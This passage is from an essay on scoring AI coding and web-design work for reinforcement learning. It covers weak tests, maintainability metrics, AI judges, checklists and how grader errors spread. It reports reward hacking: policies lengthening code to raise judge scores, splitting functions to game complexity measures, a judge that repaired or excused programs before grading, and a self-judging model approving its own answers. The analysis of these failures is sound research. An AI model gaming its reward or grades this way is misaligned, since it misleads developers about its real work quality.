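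Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of how researchers judge patches, points out that this figure counts tasks with bad tests. The share of good patches that the new tests would reject could be higher or lower. The main finding doesn't depend on those tasks. If all 53 are dropped, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of those that had passed.

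The Django password case shows how hard it can be to tell a missing test from an unfair one. The request was to change how Django passes on the password, which has to be text because of how Python runs other programs. A good engineer would probably handle a numeric password, so the new test seems fair. But GPT-5 wrote the tests with access to the developers' fix, which a policy in training would not have.

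Incomplete instructions are harder to repair than missing tests. The Qwen team and Tan both dealt with them by discarding tasks. That removes misleading rewards, but it also removes practice at working out what someone wants from a vague request, which is a normal part of a programmer's job. Rewriting the instructions would keep the tasks but still remove that practice. A single repair isn't enough for shortcuts, because they return in new forms for as long as training continues.

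Models did most of the repairs in these studies. GPT-5 strengthened the tests, a Qwen model judged the tasks, Claude rated the Dafny specifications, and an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 per strengthened task, and an open model, GLM-4.7, strengthened as many tasks as GPT-5 in a sample of 50. AI review can therefore improve a verifiable reward as well as replace human feedback, which people who argue that the signal runs out tend to overlook.

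People still caught faults that the models missed. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers named weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents, where a researcher made the final decision. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. One possible reason is that reviewers can examine an unfair test directly, but to notice a missing test they have to imagine it, which takes knowledge of how people will use the software. People aren't fully reliable at this either. Some faults survived the first screening of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI says that models have made such faults much easier to find.

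## Whether system design and visual design can be scored

Even if a developer fixed every fault in the shop's tests, the signal would still be narrow. A shared date function and copied date code both produce the right sales report, so better tests of the report can't score one above the other.

### Why structure resists testing

Bad structure usually causes no problems when a test runs. The change that exposes it, such as the shop redefining its month, may come next year or never.

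Whether a structure is bad also depends on the code around it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows two versions of a function, written for a JavaScript library, that cuts text without splitting emoji. The human version uses functions the library already has and assumes its inputs are valid. The AI agent's version checks the type of each input and adds a new helper function. Such checks are useful in a function that the library's users call directly but wasteful in a low-level one whose callers have already made them, and nobody can tell which case applies by reading the function alone.

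Good qualities also conflict. A shared date function removes duplication, but it makes the shop's reports depend on the same code. If the accounts department later closes its month on the 25th while marketing keeps the calendar month, the shared function will no longer suit both. The developer could add an option for each department, which would make the function more flexible but harder to read. A reward has to assign a weight to each of these qualities, and the right weights depend on what the shop will want later.

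### What maintainers turn down

In its 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed.

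A program can easily detect some of these faults. For example, a formatting checker can reject a badly formatted patch, and a developer could add that check to the reward with very little effort. So the gap came partly from checks that nobody had included, not only from qualities that are hard to check.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a stronger design. Four active maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

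That half overstates how much of design the tests miss, because maintainers rejected some patches that didn't fix the bug or that broke other code. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which removed one common complaint. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

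METR found only weak signs that acceptance by maintainers falls further behind test scores with each new model. One might expect the gap to widen if training on tests taught models nothing about quality. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. Models can evidently get better at things the tests don't check, although the study can't show which part of their training was responsible.

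The maintainers' verdicts would also make a noisy reward. They rejected about a third of the human-written patches their own projects had already merged. Some of these rejections reflect the study's set-up, since the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and a project's standards can change over time. But they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was about final details.

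Reviewers also judge a patch differently when they know who wrote it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 reviewers rated AI-written changes lower than human-written ones and 21 rated them higher. This bias would mostly cancel out within a GRPO group, because a model wrote every attempt, but a reward model trained on both AI-written and human-written patches could learn it.

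Maintainers also accept changes that don't work as claimed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed gain, while nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. Automated measurement would have assessed these patches more accurately than the maintainers did.

### Putting a number on structure

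If structure matters, a developer could try to measure it directly. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs and then extend their own code over several rounds, for a total of 196 rounds. In one problem, the agent writes a code-search tool for Python files. Later rounds add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has to rewrite much of that code.

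The researchers tracked two measures besides test results. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions:

weight of a function = independent paths through it × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths / weight of all functions

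A function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 20 × 10 = 200. Ten functions with four paths and 25 lines weigh 20 each, or 200 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was about twice as eroded and twice as verbose as code in 473 human-run repositories, and the human code got worse less often. Telling agents to write clean code improved their first versions, but the code then deteriorated just as fast.

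Newer models did not always do better. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies have released stronger models since, but these results suggest that structure can improve a great deal and that it doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable.

These measures would be risky as rewards. A policy could cut the 20-path function into three arbitrary pieces, each below the threshold. Erosion would fall to zero, but the code would probably be harder to follow.

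Simple measures also give conflicting results. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared code from 20 models with human solutions to the same problems. Fifteen models beat the humans on Pylint's score for conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account. A reward based on Pylint would therefore mostly reward what models already do well. Maintainers also don't treat Pylint warnings as decisive. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI refactors it studied, and many of these introduced new Pylint warnings.

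### Later changes as a test

Another approach is to have a developer make later changes to the code and see how difficult they are. This assumes, as *Needle in the Repo* (2026) and other recent benchmarks do, that good structure is whatever keeps future changes easy.

Chen and colleagues built 100 tasks from stretches of real project history that averaged 233 days. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds. Progress after each round is 0 if the code passes as many tests as it did at the start, 1 if it passes as many as the project's real later version, and negative if it passes fewer than at the start. The final score is a weighted average:

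score = sum of (γ^i × progress after round i) / sum of γ^i

When γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in all three rounds, while another scores 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.9. With γ = 1, both have an overall score of 0.6. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the steady agent still gets 0.6 but the improving one gets 0.73. As γ increased, models from some companies moved up the ranking and models from others moved down. The tests are automatic, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give later rounds.

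*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) used much larger changes. Each of its 69 tasks has five to 15 steps, and an agent gets two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes software that runs programs in Lua 5.1, a scripting language, and then upgrades the software release by release to support Lua 5.5. Each step starts from the agent's own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the nine models, passed 56.8% of steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of runs. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model completed every step in any run.

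Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Uneven task difficulty could produce a similar gap even if bad early code did not harm later work. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an 80% pass rate at every step, and half are hard, with a 10% pass rate, and no step affects the next. Agents would still pass 72% of steps after a success and 23% after a failure, because most successes come from easy tasks. Most of the checks also retest earlier behaviour, so one unfixed bug can make an agent fail several steps in a row.

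Zeng and colleagues plan a comparison in which each step starts from a sound reference solution, which would distinguish between the two explanations. They give one clear case of an inherited fault, though it was in the program's behaviour rather than its structure. An agent saw that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation called for zero, and accepted the result because it matched the code from the previous release.

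By design, the checks ignore internal structure, apart from a few stated rules such as which language to use. An agent that can work around its own tangled code still gets full marks. Whether this is a weakness depends on who will maintain the code. METR says AI systems might need less documentation and tidiness than people do, because they have more memorised knowledge and better short-term memory, but thinks this is somewhat unlikely as projects grow.

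Both benchmarks only evaluate existing models. To turn later changes into a reward for the shop's sales report, a developer could do the following:

1. Have the policy write eight patches and discard those that fail the ordinary tests.
2. Give each patched codebase to a separate agent, the same one every time, with the same follow-up request, such as ending every month on the 25th.
3. Run hidden tests on all the shop's reports.
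4. Reward the policy's original patch according to how often the separate agent succeeds.

If a patch copies the date code instead of using a shared function, the separate agent has to change every copy and may miss one. Because this agent is fixed, the score doesn't depend on the policy's own skill at making later changes. Delayed tests can make maintainability checkable to this extent.

The reward would take a lot of agent time to compute, because one follow-up attempt gives the developer little information. If the separate agent succeeds 90% of the time on the well-structured patch and 70% of the time on the other, then with one attempt at each, it succeeds only on the better patch 27% of the time and only on the worse one 7% of the time. Otherwise the result is a tie. The developer would need many attempts, and realistic follow-ups are long. The median time budget for a whole task in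 Multi-step SWE is 16 hours, so one group of eight runs could use 128 hours of agent time.

Choosing the follow-ups is harder still. If they always involve dates, the policy will learn to make only date handling flexible. If they cover every imaginable change, it may fill the code with options that nobody will use. The follow-ups could instead come from project histories, which record the changes people actually asked for next. That would be another way of reusing old human judgement, and it would work best for new software that resembles those past projects.

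Companies could also track how long code survives in real use. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that whether agents' code appears to last depends on how researchers measure survival. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since engineers sometimes leave bad code alone because they are afraid to change it.

### An agent that grades whole programs

A faster alternative is to have an agent judge the work. *The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, describes one that grades complete programs written from a description. It splits the description into a checklist, examines the program against each item, and reports the share of items satisfied and an overall score meant to reflect quality more broadly. The team tried it on 104 tasks with up to four programs each, and compared its scores with each program's results on the original project's test suite.

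At first the agent often just read the code, and approved plausible programs that didn't work. When the team told it to run tests, it tested individual functions and missed programs that were broken as a whole, for example because a part failed to load. Sometimes it repaired a program's bugs before grading it, ran tests that were already there instead of writing its own, or argued that a failing result was acceptable. It also read so much code that it lost sight of the important parts. The team dealt with these faults one at a time:

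| Instructions | Picked the best program | Average loss | Correlation with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: run tests | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| 2: also test the whole program | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.53 |
| 3: don't repair or excuse the program | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.56 |
| 4: read only the code that matters | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.60 |
| 5: long lists of rules and prohibitions | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.54 |

The average loss is the average gap in test score between the best program and the one the agent picked. It did not improve between the first and fourth versions, although the agent picked the best program more often. A correct pick has no loss, so the wrong picks must have become worse, with their average loss rising from about 0.20 to 0.27.

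The fifth version shows a limit to improving a judge by adding rules. The team thinks the model could no longer follow so many instructions coherently. But some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance. In a later comparison, what appears to be the same model with the fourth set of instructions picked the best program 62.6% of the time, not 67.4%. The correlation is steadier evidence of progress because it rose with each version up to the fourth. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached a correlation of 0.71 with the same instructions.

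The standard here is again a test suite. Two programs that pass the same tests get the same score even if one has tangled code, so an agent that marked that program down would lower its own correlation with the tests. A correlation of 0.6 is evidence that the agent can partly substitute for tests where nobody has written any, but not that it can recognise good design.

The grades did have some value in training. The team fine-tuned a model on 9,139 programs that the agent had rated highly, and the model's benchmark score rose from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen programs raised it to 21.6. Training on all 19,050 programs raised it to 24.8, so doubling the data helped slightly more than selecting it by grade.

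### Ranking models and comparing pages

For web pages, the Qwen team compared its judge with people. This judge sees screenshots and source code, and scores a page on a checklist of about 26 items. The team had it score pages that eight models had made for 671 tasks, using two different models as the judge:

| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Pairs of models in the same order | Individual comparisons that agreed |
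|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 34–36% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the people ranked the eight models in the same order. The counts of pairs follow from a second correlation that the team reports. By both measures, the judges ranked the models much as people did. But they agreed with people on well under half of the 15,698 individual comparisons, and the judge whose ranking was closer to people's agreed with them less often.

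If every comparison had a winner and a loser, 34% agreement would be worse than tossing a coin. A judge that bad could hardly have ranked the models so well, so ties are the likely explanation. The main text of *The Verification Horizon* does not define the agreement figure or explain how the team counted ties. Suppose people always chose a winner, but the judge gave both pages the same score in 40% of comparisons and was right in 65% of the rest. If the team counted the judge's ties as disagreements, agreement would be 0.6 × 65% = 39%. Consistent with this explanation, agreement rose by one to two percentage points when stricter instructions spread out the judge's scores, which should reduce ties. The judge may therefore compare pages better than the figures suggest, but the published numbers don't show how much better.

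A judge can rank models accurately even when its individual comparisons are unreliable, because random errors cancel out over many tasks. Suppose a judge prefers the better of two models in only 55% of comparisons. Over 671 independent tasks, the better model will win the majority more than 99% of the time.

Training can't rely on that average in the same way. Under GRPO, the judge has to tell apart eight pages that one policy made for the same task. These pages are probably more alike than pages from eight different models, and tied scores remove training signal.

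Random errors cancel out over many updates, so they mainly slow training. Consistent errors are more harmful, and a ranking of models can hide them. If a judge overrates pages with large photographs, and all eight models use photographs about equally often, the ranking will still be right. But a policy trained on the judge's scores will learn to add photographs. For training, agreement on individual pages therefore matters more than agreement on which model is best.

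### Judging a page by using it

When the team trained a policy against judges that were given only code and static screenshots, the policy consistently learned to write more and more styling and script code, because longer code raised its scores. Such judges also can't check whether a menu opens or a form rejects an invalid email address.

The team then built a judge that operates the page:

1. A model reads the page's structure and the checklist, and plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms.
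2. A browser carries out the actions and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores the page from frames of the recording, the source code and the checklist.

Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting an agent decide after each click, and it prevents one bad decision from leading to others. But the plan can't adapt if, say, an unexpected pop-up covers a button.

Training with this judge produced higher test scores than training with the static ones, and code length stayed stable. The team attributes this to basing the reward on the page's behavior rather than its source. But the judge still reads the source, so a policy might still find ways to raise its score through the code itself. Long code may just count for less when the judge also has evidence that a button doesn't work.

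The best evidence for the new judge comes from a benchmark that people grade. The team had a model make four web pages for each task, used the judge to choose among them, and trained the model on the chosen pages. The model's score on the benchmark rose from 78 to 84, so an AI judge can improve web pages in ways that people notice. It is less clear how much of the gain came from better visual design, since people also prefer pages that work. In the checklists for the static judge, 64% of the items covered function, content and technical quality, and 26% covered visual style and layout.

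### Partial credit

Checklists reduce noise in a judge's scores. Dash and colleagues worked out when this makes them a better reward than a single verdict. Suppose a page has to meet five requirements. With a single verdict, one mistake by the judge changes the reward from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. With a checklist, the reward is the share of requirements met, so one mistake changes it by only 0.2. If mistakes on different items are independent, the variance of the reward is at most

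1 / (4 × number of items)

The average of five yes/no items has a variance of at most 0.05 if the judge's errors are independent, compared with at most 0.25 for a single verdict. The benefit shrinks if the errors are correlated. For example, an attractive page can make the judge generous on every item.

The drawback of a checklist is that incomplete work earns credit. A shop page that meets four of five requirements gets 0.8, even if the missing one is a working checkout button. Partial credit can help early in training, though. When no attempt meets all five requirements, a strict pass-or-fail reward gives every attempt 0 and provides no learning signal, while a checklist can still score the closest attempts higher.

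The training method in *Soft-SVeRL* can discount partial credit by giving a complete answer a reward of 1 and an incomplete one a set fraction of its checklist score. Under GRPO, this discount has no effect when every attempt in a group is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels any common factor. Until some attempt satisfies every item, a policy can still learn to satisfy the easy items and neglect the hard one.

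Dash and colleagues tested checklists on instructions that a program can verify, such as using exactly three bullet points. With a smaller model as the judge, training on checklists led to 84.2% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for training on single verdicts. With a larger judge, single verdicts did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0% for checklists. This fits the theory, because a more accurate judge leaves less noise for a checklist to remove.

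The quality of the checklist mattered more. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, accuracy was 75.1% with checklists written by the policy's starting model, 82.4% with checklists written by a stronger model, and 85.9% with checklists containing the actual requirements. A judge can still be too lenient when it uses a checklist. When one model served as both policy and judge and each update changed both, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, apparently because the model became more likely to approve its own answers.

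Design is harder to divide into separate pass-or-fail items. Five elements on a page may each be suitably prominent but together can compete for attention and make the page tiring to read. In the shop's code, "avoids duplication" and "keeps the reports independent" are both reasonable items, but no patch can fully satisfy both. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that separate items may not suit subjective tasks, and they did not test their method on code or design.

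### Whose taste

Even a judge that predicted people's preferences perfectly would face the difficulty that people want different things. Suppose half of a company's users like web pages packed with information and half like sparse ones, and they rate three designs out of ten:

| Design | Users who like dense pages | Users who like sparse pages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
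| Sparse | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| In between | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

When some users prefer a dense page and others a sparse one, a policy trained on their average rating will learn to make a page in between, which is nobody's favourite. Pairwise preferences also lose information. If half the users choose the dense page and half the sparse one, a reward model gives the two pages the same score, just as it would if users had no preference.

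GRPO can make this worse because it measures each attempt only relative to the others in its group. If four attempts score 7.0 and four score 7.1, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 3 and 9. A slight average preference for one style can therefore push a policy towards it as hard as a strong preference would, and over many updates the other styles may disappear.

Annotators sometimes disagree because some of them have overlooked a fault, rather than because their tastes differ. The Qwen team found that a good rubric made its human annotators agree more often, partly because it discouraged them from favouring impressive pages that didn't work. But a rubric that told everyone to prefer sparse pages would also increase agreement, by suppressing a real difference in taste.

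Developers can avoid some of the averaging by scoring work against what a particular person or team wants. A judge could read a request for a dense trading screen and mark a sparse one down. For code, the repository records much of what its maintainers like, including how they name things and where they put shared functions. This fits Anrui Gu's argument that subjective skills need well-chosen human supervision, since someone has to decide whose preferences count. Scoring this way works less well for a new product whose owner has asked only for a page that looks good. The judge has to guess what the owner wants, and if it makes the same guess every time, the policy will learn to give every such owner the same kind of page.

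## What a model learns from another model's verdicts

For AI review to replace human judgement in training, the policy must learn something from the judge, but a verdict conveys very little information. In a GRPO run, the judge scores each of the policy's attempts, and its reasoning affects the policy only through those scores.

### Copying text and learning from verdicts

People who worry about AI systems training on AI output often cite model collapse, the decline of models trained on other models' writing. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this. Later models predicted real text less well. Given a passage about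 medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote instead about something translated into more than 100 languages.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages that a model writes. If the next model trains on 1,000 of those passages, there is a 37% chance that none contains the fact. A model that learned only from those passages would never write it, and neither would its successors.

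Collapse is much less of a problem if developers keep real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when generated text was added to the real data instead of replacing it. The final model can still be worse than one trained on real data alone, according to work cited in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

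Checking the generated data also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), even imperfect verifiers prevented collapse on two tasks, news summarisation and a matrix calculation. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images, using only those a verifier accepted. Its digits ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real images.

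But Yi and colleagues also prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining makes the model converge on the verifier's own estimate. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the end result. If the verifier is biased, early gains can level off or reverse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports this kind of reversal in language models when each round used the same amount of filtered data. Increasing the amount each round mostly prevented it.

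These results don't settle what happens when a policy trains on verdicts. Model collapse comes from copying text word by word, including its errors and gaps, whereas verdicts only select among the policy's own attempts. The policy can still lose variety, as some RLVR experiments found, but that can happen even with a perfect answer key. The finding that a biased verifier can determine the outcome of training is more relevant here.

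### What a grader's knowledge is worth

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured what a policy learns from its grader. In 814 GRPO runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while declining scored 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than declining only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 different test questions.

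The graders included an answer key, five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. One of the small judges also graded with the reference answer in view. Each small judge gave a probability that an answer was right, and the researchers chose how high it had to be for the answer to count as accepted. These are the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with a small Qwen model as the judge in the rows that mention one:

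| Grader | Score on new questions | Questions declined | Known capitals of former states declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 7% | 0% |
| Small judge with reference answer | 85.9 | 11% | 0% |
| Llama's own majority vote | 82.9 | 20% | 11% |
| Small judge, lenient | 81.7 | 1% | 0% |
| Small judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 81.0 | 26% | 42% |
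| Small judge, very strict | 69.0 | 61% | 98% |

The score is the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100, recalculated with the true answers. Graders that had the answers raised it by three to five points, but having the answers may not have been the reason. To test this, Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained model under a simple rule. They asked the untrained model every question 32 times, used its most common answer, and counted it as declining the questions on which its answers agreed least, so that it declined as many questions as the trained model did.

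Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, averaged over models and datasets. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference answer scored 1.0 points above it, but both of these differences could be due to chance. So training mostly taught the models to do in one attempt what they could already do with 32 attempts and a vote.

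The researchers also followed individual questions. Training with the three graders that knew the answers changed 1.5 to 2.0 answers in a hundred from wrong to right, and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Training on a model's own vote caused similar changes, although that vote contained no outside knowledge. Subtracting the effect of training on the model's own vote leaves a gain of 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per hundred new questions that can be credited to the grader's knowledge.

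Most individual mistakes didn't spread either. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model tended to memorise it for that question only. This makes sense, because learning the capital of Yugoslavia gives a model no information about the capital of Kazakhstan. But the form of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions.

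### Twelve rejected answers

A judge's errors spread much further when they affect a whole kind of question. The very strict judge accepted an answer only if it gave that answer a probability above about 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96. Llama correctly answered 12 of the training set's 17 questions about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

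Yue and Vance then asked Llama about 270 former states that were not in the training set. Before training, it had known 187 of their capitals. After training, it declined to give 98% of those, though it still answered nearly every question about present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had declined to give, so it hadn't forgotten them.

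To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, they replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied the rejections of another strict judge, a Mistral model, and changed only its verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states:

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Capitals Llama declined | Capitals Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
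| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The first row shows that strict grading does some damage wherever the rejections fall. Each figure is also the average of only two runs, and one Llama run with none of the twelve rejected still lost 54% of the capitals. A more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key, gives clearer evidence. The researchers used it to train Llama three times with all twelve answers accepted and three times with all twelve rejected. Llama declined 5% of the capitals when the twelve were accepted and 90% when they were rejected.

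GRPO's arithmetic helps explain how twelve questions out of 750 can have such an effect. Suppose the model answers "Rome" in seven of eight attempts and "I don't know" in the other. If the judge rejects "Rome", the rewards are seven 0s and one 0.5. GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so the "I don't know" attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. A policy can get this reward on all the rejected questions by learning to decline questions about former states. Llama even declined 62% to 95% of the questions about former states' capitals where the very strict judges would have accepted the correct answer.

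The loss barely showed in the usual measures. Llama knew only 11 former-state capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions, so declining all of them would lower its accuracy by about 1.5 points. Models trained on the very strict judges' verdicts also declined no more known answers overall than models that had learned to decline equally often from random rejections (25.5 per hundred questions, compared with 26.6). The judges had mainly changed which answers the models withheld.

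When the small judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama stopped giving 42% of the capitals of former states that it knew. A developer might still have seen an improvement, because Llama gave a third as many wrong answers as it did with the lenient judge and scored nearly the same.

The researchers found a similar loss on questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama models trained with very strict judges declined to answer 83% of the questions they had previously answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. The loss is therefore less likely to be specific to former states, though both kinds of question come from PopQA.

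### Why a vote of five judges didn't help

A majority vote removes errors that most judges don't make. Suppose each of five judges wrongly rejects 20% of good answers. If their errors are independent, the majority rejects only about 6%. If they all reject the same answers, the majority still rejects 20%. If each judge rejects 70% of good answers about former states, the majority rejects 84% of them even when the errors are independent.

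The judges came from different developers but had similar weaknesses. At the very strict setting, when one of four judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers about former states. After training on its verdicts, Qwen declined to answer 85% of the questions about capitals, and Llama declined 95%.

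Panels may still be useful. The five judges together were better than any one of them at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a developer could use that advantage to make the panel less strict. Yue and Vance found that a more lenient panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, while single judges that accepted as many wrong answers rejected four to eight. They didn't train a model with the lenient panel.

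*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) rewarded a policy for giving the answer on which a panel of other models agreed. For a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on a maths benchmark by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for training on the true answers and 1.5 for training on the policy's own majority answer. The other models evidently didn't share enough of the policy's mistakes to spoil the reward. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, rewarding agreement with the panel and rewarding agreement with the policy's own majority worked about equally well.

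### A model's own vote as the reward

Yue and Vance also tested a grader with no outside knowledge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, their shared answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Across six combinations of model and dataset, training with the vote scored an average of 0.2 points below training with the real answer key, well within the margin of error. The models also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals they knew. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, which scored 3.4 points lower with the vote because the model was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, they were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 to agree fixed the problem, but a developer would need some questions with known answers to find that out.

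Both sides of the exhaustion argument can cite this result. A judge of similar ability added almost no knowledge and could do real damage, which supports the claim that AI review is a poor replacement for human judgement. But the models already gave the right answer in most of their attempts, so they needed very little outside knowledge to become more reliable.

That second kind of gain is limited. Yue and Vance calculate that the best rule based on Llama's own votes would score 84.9 on PopQA, while knowing exactly which of its answers were right would raise the score to 89.9. Sonnet as the judge beat the model's own vote by an average of 2.0 points, and the small judge with the reference answer beat it by 3.1, so knowledge still helped somewhat.

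Here the votes were fixed before training. Many other methods recount the votes as the policy changes, so a mistake can reinforce itself. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this as a race between the leading answers, in which the reward favours whichever answer the model already prefers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on science questions earned sharply higher rewards, then got worse at the task. Only a maths-specialised model trained on maths remained stable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that agreement gives no independent guarantee that an answer is correct.

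Agreement can still work well as a training signal. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) showed a model its own majority answer, then trained it to reason the same way without seeing that answer. On new problems, the model did as well as one trained with the true answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests checking whether the errors across a whole batch of tasks have something in common. This fits the trivia experiments, in which isolated errors mostly affected only their own questions, while errors about a category spread to other questions.

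### From trivia to code

The trivia results probably understate how much a policy can learn from a judge of code. Learning one fact rarely helps a model answer questions about another, but programming lessons often apply to many tasks. If a judge rejects the special case for 31 March in the shop's sales report, the policy could learn to avoid hard-coded dates in other projects.

For the same reason, a judge's blind spots could also spread to the policy in coding tasks. Suppose a judge often rejects correct patches that change a shared date function because they look risky. The policy might learn to copy the function's code instead, and the tests would still pass. Yue and Vance didn't test this. Coding policies also don't usually earn half marks for declining a task, so a policy would have to find another approach that works to avoid the rejected one.

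The researchers considered a second experiment with open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so it couldn't have tested the effect. Their training runs were also short and used a penalty to keep each model close to its starting point. Without the penalty, models changed between 22% and 94% of their answers to new questions, so longer or less constrained training might transfer more knowledge or do more damage.

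### Judges that improved maths and code

Two studies found larger benefits from model judges. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems, using a method they call RLLM, in which a language model reasons about each answer before scoring it. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, added a judge's score to test results when training a coding agent. The judges had different advantages:

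| Judge | Stronger than the policy? | Saw a reference answer? | Labels used to train it as a judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues: same model as policy | no | no | none | 3.6 points |
| Aggarwal and colleagues: 32-billion-parameter model | yes | no | a 120-billion-parameter model's verdicts | 8.2 points |
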